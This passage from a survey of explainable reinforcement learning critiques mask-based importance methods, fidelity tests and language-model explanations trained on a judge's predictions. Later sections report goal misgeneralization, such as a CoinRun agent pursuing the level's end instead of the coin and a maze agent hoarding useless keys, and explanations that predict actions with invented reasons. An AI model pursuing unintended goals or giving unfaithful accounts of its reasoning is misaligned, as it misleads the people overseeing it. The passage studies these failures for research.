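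RICE's reward closely resembles the one in *Lazy-MDPs*. In an episode of fixed length, adding $\alpha$ to the reward for each random action has the same effect as subtracting $\alpha$ for each action the agent chooses. Unlike a lazy agent, which can learn better actions, RICE's mask network can only keep the frozen agent's action or replace it with a random one.

### Agents that make mistakes

The argument for RICE's assumption is that a trained agent performs much better than an untrained one. That is usually true on average, but the assumption has to hold in every state. A driving agent may handle nearly all traffic well and still pull into an occupied lane at one junction, where a random action might be safer. The mask network would then earn both a higher return and a bonus for replacing the agent's action, so it would mark the agent's worst mistake as unimportant.

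The StateMask paper had already tested this simplification by training mask networks to maximise the masked return, with a similar bonus, on four agents that had not learned to play well. Three were halfway through training, and the fourth was the weakest of three available penalty takers in a football game. In every game, the simplified version changed the agents' returns more than StateMask did. The change was 28.57% against StateMask's 12.89% in the board game Breakthrough, and 3.86% against 2.57% in Pong. It was also worse at identifying important steps. The paper's explanation is that the simplified version replaces the actions that make the agent lose, so the masked agent plays better than the original.

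StateMask has a different problem with mistakes, which the paper acknowledges. The effects of good and bad steps can cancel out. Suppose an agent wins half its games, and each game contains one good move and one blunder. Replacing the good move with a random action lowers the chance of winning by 0.30, and replacing the blunder with one raises it by the same amount. Both methods get a bonus of 0.01 for each replaced action, and the best score in each column is in bold.

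| Actions replaced | Chance of winning | StateMask: minus the gap, plus bonus | RICE: return plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Good move | 0.20 | −0.29 | 0.21 |
| Blunder | 0.80 | −0.29 | **0.81** |
| Both | 0.50 | **0.02** | 0.52 |

RICE keeps the good move and misses the blunder. StateMask misses both, although it would find the blunder if there were no good move to offset it. Their effects can also cancel out across games, because StateMask compares average returns. RL-in-RL avoids this by measuring the reward error in each state before averaging.

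In *RICE*'s experiments, its simplified method identified important steps about as well as StateMask in eight tasks, and its training took 16.8% less time on average. The agents being explained had trained until they stopped improving, so they may have met the assumption more closely than the half-trained ones. In one of *RICE*'s driving examples, the method did highlight a mistake, the moment when the car crossed two lanes into the path of another vehicle. Under its objective, the method should highlight that moment only if a random action would have been even worse on average.

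### The fidelity test

Guo and colleagues devised a test for comparing rankings of steps, and StateMask uses it too. For each recorded episode, the tester

1. takes the highest-ranked steps, such as the top 10%, and finds the longest unbroken run among them;
2. replays the episode up to the start of that run;
3. makes the agent act at random until the run ends;
4. lets the agent finish the game and compares the final reward with the original.

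If the run has length $l$ in an episode of $L$ steps and the reward changes by $d$, the score is

$$\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change. A run of 5 steps out of 100 that changes the reward by half the maximum scores $\log(0.5/0.05) \approx 2.3$. A run of 20 steps that changes it by the maximum scores only 1.6, so the test favours short runs with large effects. Guo and colleagues used the opposite sign, so in their results a lower score is better.

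The StateMask experiments covered ten games: CartPole, Pendulum, Pong, two contests between simulated humanoid robots, StarCraft II, Connect 4, Tic-Tac-Toe, Breakthrough and the card game DouDizhu. StateMask had the highest fidelity score in every game, whether the researchers used the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of steps. They attribute its large lead over EDGE in StarCraft II and DouDizhu to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes.

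Many of the highlighted steps make sense. In Pong, they were the frames where the ball approached the agent's paddle. In a Connect 4 game that the agent won, they were the agent's first move and its last two moves. In StarCraft II, StateMask marked the early steps, when the agent built up its army, and gave little weight to the final steps, when the opponent's army was already beaten and the agent's units would attack by themselves.

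The comparison favours StateMask in two ways. First, the test measures what happens when the agent acts at random, which is also what StateMask learns from, while EDGE learns to predict rewards from ordinary play. Second, one of the competing methods is weak because it ranks steps by the state's value $V(s)$. In Pong, $V(s)$ is high just after a winning shot, when the agent has nothing left to do. *StateMask* cites Huang and colleagues for this method, but their formula compares actions. The lazy gap, which *StateMask* tests separately, is much closer to what they proposed.

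Another weakness is that the test uses only the longest run, though several separate moments may decide an episode's outcome. Guo and colleagues suggest testing more than one run in future work. *RICE* changes the test slightly by sliding a fixed-length window along the episode and choosing the position with the highest average importance.

In a separate check of StateMask's own objective, the researchers compared the agent's average return over 500 games with and without the mask network. The difference averaged 5.17% of the agent's return across the ten games, ranging from 0.00% in CartPole to 14.98% in DouDizhu.

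A small difference means little unless the network also replaces many actions. In five of the ten games, including CartPole, the researchers set the weight $w$ of the bonus for replacing actions to zero. A network that replaced nothing would have had no error in those games. They plot how often the network replaced actions only for Pong and one of the robot contests, so the errors in the other games are hard to interpret.

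### Repairing an agent from its critical steps

If a ranking finds the moments that decide a game, it should also show where an agent needs more practice. An attacker can use the same ranking to choose when to interfere with the agent.

Guo and colleagues repaired agents with a look-up table. They replayed each lost game ten times with random actions at five consecutive critical steps. Whenever the agent won, they recorded the states and actions from those steps. Later, if the agent reached almost the same state, it took the recorded action instead of its own. This raised the win rate by 2.75 percentage points in Pong and by 2.91 and 1.21 points in the two robot contests. StateMask tested the table in the same two contests, using EDGE's rankings, and found no improvement in either.

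They preferred to continue training the agent from the start of the critical run to the end of the game. Strong agents improved only slightly, for instance by 1.87 points in Pong and 2.40 in Connect 4. The four weak agents improved much more:

| Ranking used | Pong | Penalty taker | Connect 4 | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | +5.80 | +7.42 | +24.80 | +68.40 |
| State value | +5.40 | +8.43 | +35.80 | +65.80 |
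| Lazy gap | +12.00 | +4.78 | +36.20 | +68.80 |
| StateMask | +13.60 | +10.26 | +37.60 | +69.00 |

StateMask's ranking gave the largest gain in every game, but in Breakthrough the gains from all four rankings were within about 3 points of each other. Half-trained agents still have a lot to learn, so any extra training may help them. The comparison did not include an agent that received the same amount of training from randomly chosen steps.

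*RICE* includes this control. It also changes retraining by starting some games from a critical step and the rest from the normal starting position, and by giving the agent a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The table shows average final rewards for four of the eight tasks. In the malware task, the agent alters files to test a malware detector, and the figure is its success rate in percent.

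| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Only from critical steps | RICE from random steps | RICE from critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Malware test | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

In driving and network defence, the choice of steps clearly mattered, since random steps did worse than ordinary further training. In Hopper, random steps produced about 86% of the improvement, so the explanation contributed little. The malware results varied by about 8 points between runs, which makes the advantage of chosen steps less certain there. Replacing RICE's rankings with StateMask's gave nearly the same results (16.28 in driving and −20.07 in network defence).

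Training only from critical steps made the agents worse in driving and network defence. Results from the malware task suggest why. An agent that began with a success rate of 33.8% reached 50.8% after this training when tested from the critical steps, but only 36.2% when tested from the normal start. It had learned to handle those moments without getting much better at the whole task. Training from a mix of both starts raised the rate to 58.4%, and adding the bonus for unfamiliar states raised it to 68.2%.

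In the same task, an explanation helped the researchers find a flaw in the reward function. The agent often repeated one action several times and earned a similar reward each time, but the mask network rated only the first as important. The reward function was comparing each altered file with the original instead of with the previous version. The researchers corrected this and also enlarged the intermediate rewards. An agent trained with the new rewards succeeded 72.0% of the time, up from 42.2%.

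Retraining of this kind needs a simulator that can return to a chosen state and an agent that already reaches useful states. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the agent had hardly moved from its starting point, so none of its steps was a helpful place to restart. Only the bonus for unfamiliar states had any effect.

### Several agents at once

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends StateMask to groups of agents. Each agent has its own mask network and shares a list of the states it has found to be critical. The others use these lists to avoid testing similar states again. In Pong, each agent plays in a separate copy of the game, so the agents share findings without affecting each other's play.

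MAGIC-MASK trains the agents and their mask networks together instead of explaining a frozen agent, so its results are hard to compare with StateMask's. Maliha and Hougen report higher final rewards than with StateMask, EDGE and other explanation methods, but these could come from better exploration and don't show that the explanations are more accurate. They also report an average reward of 22.5 on Pong, which is puzzling because an agent can't earn more than 21 in a standard game.

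The training objective for the mask networks is also unclear. The main formula pushes each network's average output towards 0.5, which a network could achieve by outputting 0.5 for every state. The full procedure adds a term for preserving the reward, but Maliha and Hougen do not give a formula for that term.

In Maliha and Hougen's most relevant test, the agents act at random at the steps each method marks as critical. In Pong, the reward fell by 15.1% with MAGIC-MASK's steps and by 12.4% with StateMask's. Maliha and Hougen first say that a larger fall means a better choice of steps, but then describe MAGIC-MASK as having the smallest fall. Their first statement matches the fidelity test and would mean the figures favour MAGIC-MASK. However, the advantage is small, and the two methods were not tested on the same agents.

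## Learning explanations that let people predict the agent

A reader can't tell from a mask or a list of critical steps what the agent will do. Someone who knows that the ball mattered in Pong still has to work out whether the paddle will go up or down, and Atrey and colleagues found that researchers often filled such gaps with interpretations they never tested. An interpreter can instead aim to help people predict the agent's behaviour, in which case an explanation succeeds if it improves their predictions.

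Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue for testing explanations by whether they help people predict the agent's actions. Studies with human participants usually ask them to rate how clear or satisfying an explanation is, which measures their opinions but not whether the explanation works. In a prediction test, a participant sees a state and an explanation and names the agent's next action, and the researcher checks the answer against the policy.

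Gyevnar and Towers also list drawbacks of this test. Some actions are easy to guess without an explanation. One correct guess is little evidence that the reader knows where the agent is heading in an episode of a thousand steps, so they suggest asking about the agent's goals as well. The test also rules out explanations that name the next action, because the reader could copy it. These problems get worse when prediction becomes a training reward, since training favours whatever earns the reward, including easy guesses and copied answers.

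### Best and worst futures

*Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, Cooper and Bannay, 2023) explains an agent by showing three short futures from its current state: the best case, the worst case and the most probable one. The agent follows the same policy in all three, and only the random outcomes of its actions differ. The first test environment is Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes in it. If the agent tries to move down, it goes down, left or right with probability 1/3 each.

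A future, or *scenario*, is a sequence $\sigma$ of $k$ steps. Its probability is

$$\Pr(\sigma) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi(a_{i-1} \mid s_{i-1})\; p(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, a_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the environment moves to the next state. The best case is the scenario with the highest reward, normally counted at the last step, and the worst case is the one with the lowest.

Checking every scenario is possible only when $k$ is small. With three outcomes per step, there are 243 scenarios of five steps and about 3.5 billion of 20 steps. Saulières and colleagues prove that a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. In their proof, an agent always chooses to stay put, while chance moves it from one person to one of that person's friends. After it has visited $k+1$ different people, its reward is the number of pairs among them who are not friends. The reward is 0, the worst possible, exactly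 when they are all friends with each other. A fast way to find worst cases would therefore also find groups of mutual friends in any network, and nobody knows how to do that quickly for large groups. The problem is W[1]-hard, so no algorithm is likely to keep the running time to a fixed power of the environment's size as $k$ grows.

The researchers approximate the answer by treating the environment as a second player, which observes the agent's state and chosen action and picks one of the outcomes that chance could have produced. A favourable environment receives the agent's own reward, while a hostile one receives roughly the opposite. In Frozen Lake, the hostile environment gets 1 when the agent falls into a hole and −1 when it reaches the goal. A push in a bad direction may bring a reward only several steps later, so the environment has to learn by reinforcement, and the researchers train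 it with the same algorithm they used for the agent. After training, producing a scenario takes only $k$ steps, with the agent picking each action and the learned environment picking each outcome.

Producing the most probable scenario requires no training, because the program follows the most likely outcome at each step. But this can miss the most likely sequence. Suppose the first step leads to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. A leads to either of two places with equal probability, and B always leads to the same place. The program goes through A and produces a sequence with probability 0.30, although the sequence through B has probability 0.40.

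The second environment has four drones that try to cover as much of a 10 × 10 grid as possible without hitting trees or each other, while wind blows them about. To score their scenarios, Saulières and colleagues ran the agent 10,000 times from each starting state under the environment's normal randomness. The best-case score is the share of runs that did no better than the best-case scenario, and the worst-case score is the share that did no worse than the worst-case scenario. The score for the most probable scenario is its distance from the average run on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

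| Environment | Starting states | Best-case score | Worst-case score | Most probable: distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Drones | 30 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The scores mean more in Frozen Lake than in the drone task. Five steps in Frozen Lake allow at most 243 scenarios, so 10,000 runs include practically all of them, and a score of 1 shows that the learned environment found the true best or worst case. Four drones in the wind for six steps allow up to $4^{24}$ scenarios, about 280 trillion, so a perfect score only shows that outcomes worse or better than the one found are rare. Ties also count in a scenario's favour, and the drones reached the maximum reward in 21 of the 30 most probable scenarios, which makes a high best-case score easy to get.

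In one drone example, the hostile wind crashed two drones and left the others badly placed, but the example doesn't show how likely such an outcome is. The wind blows left with probability 0.1, so the chance that it blows one drone left six times in a row is one in a million. The formal definition lets a researcher exclude outcomes that are much less likely than the most likely one, but the learned environments ignore these probabilities.

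A hostile environment can also be informative when it fails. On a 7 × 7 map where a careful agent could avoid every hole, the hostile environment learned nothing, because no push could make the agent fall in. Saulières and colleagues take this as strong evidence of a good policy. That evidence is convincing on a map they designed to be safe, but on an unfamiliar map, a hostile environment with too little training would fail in the same way. They note that the learned environments are less reliable in states the agent rarely visits. They also did not test whether the three scenarios help people predict the agent.

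### Sampling futures without training

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) predicts the agent's actions without a second learner. Its method, SPOT, draws 100 actions from the agent's policy in the current state and merges the duplicates. It then tries each distinct action once in a simulator and repeats the process from the resulting states, to a depth of three. With four possible actions, the whole tree takes at most 84 simulator steps. The most frequently sampled branch shows what the agent will probably do, and the second most sampled first action shows the main alternative.

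SPOT varies the agent's actions, whereas the method of Saulières and colleagues varies the environment's response. Because SPOT simulates each action only once, it will usually miss a rare disaster that follows a common action, which a hostile environment is trained to find. However, no part of SPOT can fail because of poor training. Gozlan and Goldman prove that the most frequently sampled action is the policy's most probable action if the sample is large enough, but a program with access to the policy can read that action directly.

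Gozlan and Goldman tried SPOT on simulated traffic lights, with a human operator who can overrule the agent. A stopped car blocked one lane beyond the range of the sensors, so the agent's input still showed light traffic. Soon afterwards, the agent strongly preferred to keep the current signal, but SPOT's tree predicted less waiting if the signal changed, and SPOT advised the operator to intervene. Shapley values for the same decision could only divide the credit among the sensor readings. But SPOT built this tree in the simulator that contained the stopped car. At a real junction, the operator's simulator would not include a breakdown that the sensors had missed. Gozlan and Goldman have not yet tested whether SPOT improves people's decisions.

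### Rewarding sentences for what they reveal

A language model can put an explanation into words, and a reader's predictions can supply its reward. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, a different group from the one behind RL-in-RL, train an interpreter in this way:

1. The interpreter reads a record of the last few steps of a game, with the agent's latest action removed, and writes an explanation of that action.
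2. A second language model, the judge, reads the record and the explanation, followed by the words "Therefore, the missing action is". It gives a probability to each possible action.
3. The interpreter earns more reward the more probable the true action becomes, and PPO adjusts it accordingly.

The interpreter never receives the true action. If it did, it could put the action in its first sentence and get nearly all the reward, whatever the rest of the explanation contained.

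Each sentence earns the change it causes in the judge's opinion. With $c$ for the record, $a$ for the true action and $y_{1:k}$ for the first $k$ sentences, the reward for sentence $k$ is

$$r_k = p(a \mid c, y_{1:k}) - p(a \mid c, y_{1:k-1})$$

In this invented example, the agent attacked enemy 0, and the judge gives that action a probability of 0.20 before it reads any explanation.

| Sentence | Probability of "attack enemy 0" | Reward |
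|---|---|---|
| The unit is healthy and its weapon is ready. | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Enemy 0 is the closest and is badly damaged. | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| Enemy 2 is also within range. | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| The unit will therefore attack enemy 0. | 0.90 | +0.40 |

The rewards add up to 0.70, the difference between the final probability and the initial one. The interpreter gets a further reward of 1 at the end if the predicted action is correct. Scoring each sentence helps PPO reinforce the useful ones but does not change the total. Any other text that brings the judge's probability to 0.90 earns the same total, whatever reasons it gives. The largest reward in the table goes to a sentence that contains no reason, because the interpreter can still guess the action and name it.

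### A model of the judges

Language models are imperfect substitutes for human readers, and they disagree. Yang, Zeng and colleagues collect opinions from three of them and train a *rectified flow*, a type of model that turns random noise into realistic samples, to imitate the judges' opinions. Let $z_1$ be a judge's list of scores, one for each action, and $z_0$ a list of random numbers of the same length. The program picks a random point on the straight line between them, $z_t = t z_1 + (1-t) z_0$, and trains a network $\varphi$ to predict the direction from noise to opinion:

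$$\min_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert (z_1 - z_0) - \varphi(t, z_t \mid c, y) \big\rVert^2$$

If the noise is −0.4 and the judge's score is 0.8, the direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. To evaluate a new explanation, the program starts from several samples of fresh noise, follows the predicted directions from each one to a list of scores, and averages the true action's score across the lists. An attention layer lets the network give more weight to the relevant words in the record and the explanation.

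The paper includes a theorem that is meant to show that the flow corrects the judges' errors. It assumes that each judge reports human opinion plus random noise of spread $\sigma_r$, and that the flow starts from noise of spread $\sigma$. If $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $\varepsilon$ the error in fitting the judges and $L$ a limit on how far the flow stretches distances, the flow's distance from human opinion is supposedly at most

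$$\varepsilon + L\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}\;|\sigma - \sigma_r|$$

A simple case contradicts this. Suppose there is one score, every human gives it 0.8, and the judges report 0.8 plus noise with a spread of 0.1. A flow that imitates the judges perfectly can start from noise with the same spread and add 0.8. Its output is then as noisy as the judges' reports, but by the theorem, its distance from human opinion is zero. The proof mistakenly treats the distance between the judges and the humans as zero, although the paper's next lemma gives it as $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}\,\sigma_r$. Averaging many samples from the flow would cancel random noise, but averaging many judges would too, so the case for using the flow depends on the experiments.

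### Results in StarCraft

The main reinforcement learning test uses small battles from StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit. Yang, Zeng and colleagues trained the agents with a version of PPO for teams and recorded 2,000 sequences of 30 steps, setting aside a quarter for testing. The interpreter reads four steps, which include the positions, health and weapon status of nearby units. In their example, the missing action is one of 12. A different language model, GPT-4o, then reads the interpreter's explanation and predicts the missing action.

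| How the interpreter learned | GPT-4o names the true action |
|---|---|
| No training for this task (OpenAI's o3-mini) | 45.5% |
| Imitating example explanations | 58.2% |
| Reward directly from the judges | 64.0% |
| Reward from a flow without the attention layer | 66.2% |
| Ordinary reward model, scored by sentence | 68.8% |
| Best competing method (ReFT) | 72.2% |
| Full flow, reward only at the end | 75.2% |
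| Full flow, scored by sentence | 76.4% |

The flow adds 12.4 points over direct rewards from the judges, but most of that gain disappears without the attention layer. Scoring each sentence adds only 1.2 points. The flow learns only from explanations that led a judge to the true action, so it might have learned to rank that action first regardless of the text. To check, the researchers used another language model to sort the explanations that had failed with the judges into good ones that the judges had misread and bad ones. The flow ranked the true action first for about 80% of the good explanations but only about 5% of the bad ones.

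It is harder to tell how much of the final accuracy comes from explaining. The interpreter doesn't see the agent's action, so it has to predict it, and training teaches it what these particular agents tend to do. GPT-4o's accuracy might therefore come from the prediction contained in the explanation rather than from the reasons given. The paper doesn't report GPT-4o's accuracy without any explanation, or the accuracy of a plain action predictor trained on the same records, which would help to separate the two effects. Because the action is hidden, the interpreter also sometimes argues for one the agent did not take. Nearly a quarter of the StarCraft explanations led GPT-4o to the wrong action, although people who ask why an agent acted usually know what it did.

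The human ratings come from a different task, multiple-choice maths problems. Forty-five participants each looked at three problems and picked the right answer 89.2% of the time with the new explanations, compared with 63.5% and 59.1% with two competing methods. About 60% found the new explanations the most logical. But the "decision" here is the correct answer, so a good explanation is just a good solution, and the ratings don't show that people can predict a StarCraft agent.

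In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict an agent's actions using explanations from a language model that had no extra training. They fit a decision tree to the agent's recorded behaviour, found the branch that applied in the current state, and had the language model put that branch's rules into words. Participants predicted the agent's next actions more accurately with these explanations, and found them about as helpful as a human expert's.

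Rewards from a judge that resembles real readers might close the gap between models and people. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a simulated reader to 21,263 human decisions about whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The participants making these decisions saw explanations from strong language models that were good at the task, but the participants were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. In a later randomised experiment, explanations trained on the simulated reader's success raised human accuracy to 63.7%, at least 8 percentage points above the other training methods. The participants were judging texts, not predicting an agent, but the result shows that an explanation from a capable model can be nearly useless to a person.

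### The right action for the wrong reason

A text can make an action predictable without giving the agent's reason for it. In one of the StarCraft examples in *Translate Policy to Language*, the interpreter predicted before reinforcement learning that a unit would move east to realign its formation, but the unit moved north. After training, the interpreter predicted north and gave as a possible reason that the unit might find better cover or a clearer line of sight there. The recorded states describe units and their condition but contain nothing about cover, so the new reason appears to be a guess.

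Zhang and colleagues could measure this problem because they wrote some of their agents by hand and knew the true reasons for their actions. In a simulated search and rescue task, they asked GPT-4 to predict and explain the actions of an agent that explored first and cleared rubble later. When the agent was pursuing a long-term goal, GPT-4 named the right action in 65% of cases without any information about the agent's behaviour, but gave a correct reason in only 25%. With the decision-tree rules, it named the right action in 95% of cases and gave a correct reason in all of them. For another agent with a short-term goal, GPT-4 with the same kind of rules gave a correct reason in 75% of cases but named the right action in only 40%. Each figure comes from just 20 cases, but the gaps show that GPT-4 could get either the action or the reason right while getting the other wrong.

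Yang, Zeng and colleagues reply that they aim for "behavioral (functional) faithfulness", in which the explanation reproduces what the agent does without claiming to describe its inner workings. They accept this limit because it lets one method cover agents whose internals differ greatly or are inaccessible, and because behaviour often matters most for safety. When they replaced every action named in the explanations with a blank, GPT-4o's accuracy in StarCraft fell only from 76.4% to 74.3%, so the explanations do more than name the action. However, a text can point clearly towards an action and still give a false reason for it, and an accuracy of 76.4% does not support their further claim that the method guarantees faithfulness to behaviour.

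Some evidence suggests that this kind of training makes the stated reasons follow the behaviour. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had a language model write out its reasoning and then predict how people choose between gambles, and rewarded it for accurate predictions. When they replaced the human choices with those of a program that always chooses the gamble with the highest average payoff, the reasoning changed to match. But models trained to predict the choices without any reasoning were just as accurate, so a model can predict well without giving good reasons.

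Under a stricter reward, the reader has to predict what the agent will do in a different situation from the one explained. If a unit attacked enemy 0 because that enemy was the closest, moving it away should change the action, while an invented reason would probably lead the reader to the wrong prediction. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply this idea to language models that explain their own answers. They add a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the model writes out its reasoning and answers. A simulated reader then has to predict the model's answer to the same question without the hint. Training gives more weight to reasoning that helps this reader predict better than one who sees only the model's answer, a comparison the StarCraft tests lacked. This training raised the reader's accuracy by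 35 points on questions with hints, but by only 2 points on more varied changes to the question. It also failed to carry over to hints that argued against an answer.

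## Should an explanation preserve actions or rewards?

Some explanations are masks that preserve an agent's actions, and others are sentences that help a reader predict them. Both rest on the assumption that the actions are what needs explaining. Yang and colleagues, who developed RL-in-RL, think an explanation should preserve the agent's reward instead. They compared the two aims on a driving agent in Duckietown, where the road has a white line along each edge and a yellow line down the middle.

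Their action-matching masks, made with SSINet's method, highlighted all three lines. The reward-matching masks highlighted the right white line, and showed the left one only when no other line was in view. This fits the reward, which encourages the car to stay in the right-hand lane and penalises driving on the grass beside it. Yang and colleagues add that the lane and the car have fixed widths, so the position of the right line determines where the others are. This explains why one line could be enough, but not why it should be the right-hand one, because the position of the yellow line determines where the right line is just as well.

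### Four tests of the yellow line

Yang and colleagues wanted to find out whether the extra lines in the action-matching masks were a mistake, so they first removed one line at a time from the road and measured the agent's return, averaged over 100 random seeds. The return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left white line, and fell sharply without the right white line.

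The agent's return therefore doesn't depend on the yellow line as long as the two white lines are there. The agent could still use the yellow line and fall back on a white one when the yellow one is missing. Beechey and colleagues give a numerical example of this. A car comes to a junction where a road sign shows a direction and a distance, either of which is enough to work out the correct turn. The car's expected return is 9 if it sees at least one of them and 4 if it sees neither. Removing only one doesn't change the expected return, yet the Shapley value of each is 2.5. Yang and colleagues do not report removing two lines together. Their test also measures return, which is what reward matching tries to preserve, so action matching could hardly have done better on it.

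In the second test, Yang and colleagues trained a new agent on roads without a yellow line and made action-matching masks for it. The masks still highlighted the yellow line. The researchers conclude that the masks were wrong, since an agent that never saw the line in training could not be using it.

That doesn't follow, because a network that has learned to steer by white lines may respond to any bright stripe. Action matching also penalises showing more of the frame, so if the yellow line had no effect on the agent's action, the best mask would hide it. Either the new agent did respond to the line and the masks were right, or the decoder failed to find the best mask, which would be a fault in its training and not in the aim of matching actions. Painting over the line in a few frames and comparing the agent's steering would have shown which was true.

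The third test dealt with a possible confusion between the aim and the training method, since SSINet learns by gradient descent and RL-in-RL by PPO. Yang and colleagues kept RL-in-RL as it was but changed the interpreter's reward to

$$\tilde{r} = -D(a, \tilde{a})$$

where $a$ is the agent's action from the full frame and $\tilde{a}$ its action from the masked frame. The masks again highlighted the yellow line, so PPO was not the reason that the reward-matching masks left it out.

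This is the best controlled of the four tests, although changing the target also changes the size of the errors. If hiding the yellow line changes the steering command by 0.05 but the reward by only 0.005, the same penalty on mask size may leave the line visible in the mask that preserves actions and hide it in the mask that preserves rewards. This difference in error size is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of mask kept their different patterns when Yang and colleagues varied the penalty. A delay between command and movement could also have made the one-step reward insensitive to steering, but the masks that compared rewards over ten steps, where a short delay matters less, also highlighted the white lines.

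In the last test, Yang and colleagues examined why action matching keeps the yellow line. They suspected that the line helps the agent locate itself precisely and so repeat the same action. They let the agent drive for 500 steps with the mask and 500 without it, and measured how much the two sets of actions differed. They did this on the original road, on one without the yellow line, and on one with two extra yellow lines.

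| Road | Agent's return | Divergence between masked and unmasked actions |
|---|---|---|
| No yellow line | About the same as on the original road | Larger |
| No left white line | Slightly lower | Not measured |
| No right white line | Much lower | Not measured |
| Two extra yellow lines | Not measured | Smaller |

The divergence is a rough measure because the two cars receive different frames once they have drifted apart, so an early difference can grow. Extra lines may also make the masked frame more like the original by giving the mask more to show.

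If the result is correct, though, it supports the action-matching masks. The yellow line affects this agent's exact actions, so a mask meant to preserve those actions should include it. The line, which Yang and colleagues call redundant, is redundant only for the return. Both kinds of mask agree with the measurements in the table, because one shows what the agent's steering depends on and the other shows what its return depends on.

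### When the reward is zero whatever the agent does

If every action at a step earns zero reward, a blank mask scores best under reward matching, because masks then differ only in their size penalty. Action matching avoids this problem.

Such steps are common in Atari games. Yang and colleagues played each game with 100 random seeds and counted the steps that brought a reward. An average game of Pong lasted about 1,634 steps, and only 22 of them (1.36%) brought a reward. The share was 4.37% in Breakout and 3.59% in Space Invaders.

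Comparing one-step rewards can help even less often than these figures suggest. In Pong, the point arrives after the ball has passed a paddle. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that after their agent's winning shot, its saliency centred entirely on the ball. This made sense to them because neither paddle could change the outcome any more. If the agent is about to gain a point whatever it does, both actions in the comparison earn +1, and the reward error is again zero.

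Yang and colleagues reply that their experiments already include these games, and that the K-step version can take later rewards into account. The masks they show look reasonable, and in Breakout, for example, they highlight the ball and the paddle. But if the reward comparison hardly ever favours one mask over another, it is unclear why the masks highlight these objects. The decoder works from the agent's features, which probably already respond to the ball and the paddle, so it might outline them with very little training.

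The K-step version could solve the problem in principle, but Pong would need a large $K$ because its rewards are about 73 steps apart on average. With $K = 10$, the value Yang and colleagues tried in Duckietown, the comparison would include a reward from at most about 14% of states. With $K = 73$, each action the interpreter tries would take 146 simulator steps, and many comparisons would still be tied because the agent can usually correct a single bad move.

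### When the agent has learned a different goal

Reward matching also assumes that the stated reward describes what the agent is trying to do. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can earn high reward in training while learning a different goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles. The only reward came from a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

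*CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, writes the two goals as reward functions. The true reward $R$ is 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and the reward it seems to pursue, $R'$, is 1 when it first reaches the right of the level. These are practically the same in training, so preserving one preserves the other. Once the coin moves, features that guide the agent past it to the end of the level can matter a great deal for $R'$ but not at all for $R$.

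Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments shows more clearly what a reward-matching mask could miss. The agent collects keys in a maze and is rewarded only for using them to open chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in a corner of the screen.

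Anyone watching the agent would want to know what it was after. A step towards a useless key earns no reward, and neither does a step in most other directions, so a mask that only has to match the one-step reward can hide both the key and the pictures in the corner. A mask that has to match the agent's actions must show whatever attracts the agent, because the agent would go somewhere else if that were hidden. A mask that matches rewards over $K$ steps would show the key only if the detour to it delayed the opening of a chest within those $K$ steps.

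Reward matching works better for an agent that has the right goal but relies on the wrong cue. The built-in opponent in Pong constantly follows the ball, so an agent can work out where to put its own paddle by watching the opponent's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found agents that did this in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). The agents scored highly, and maps of the important pixels suggested sensible reasons for their actions, but they failed even to catch the ball when the opponent's paddle was hidden. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reports that performance also drops if the opponent stops moving while the ball is on its way to the agent. Since the opponent's paddle helps these agents win points, training a mask to match rewards over a long enough horizon should favor showing that paddle.

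Replacing the stated reward with the agent's own estimate of its return, which TSCI can already include in its objective, would not avoid the problem of wrong goals in CoinRun, because the agent's policy was just to keep moving right, whatever the estimate. Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate, which was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere and highest when the agent was touching the end wall. But when they made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

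### Copying the agent where mistakes are expensive

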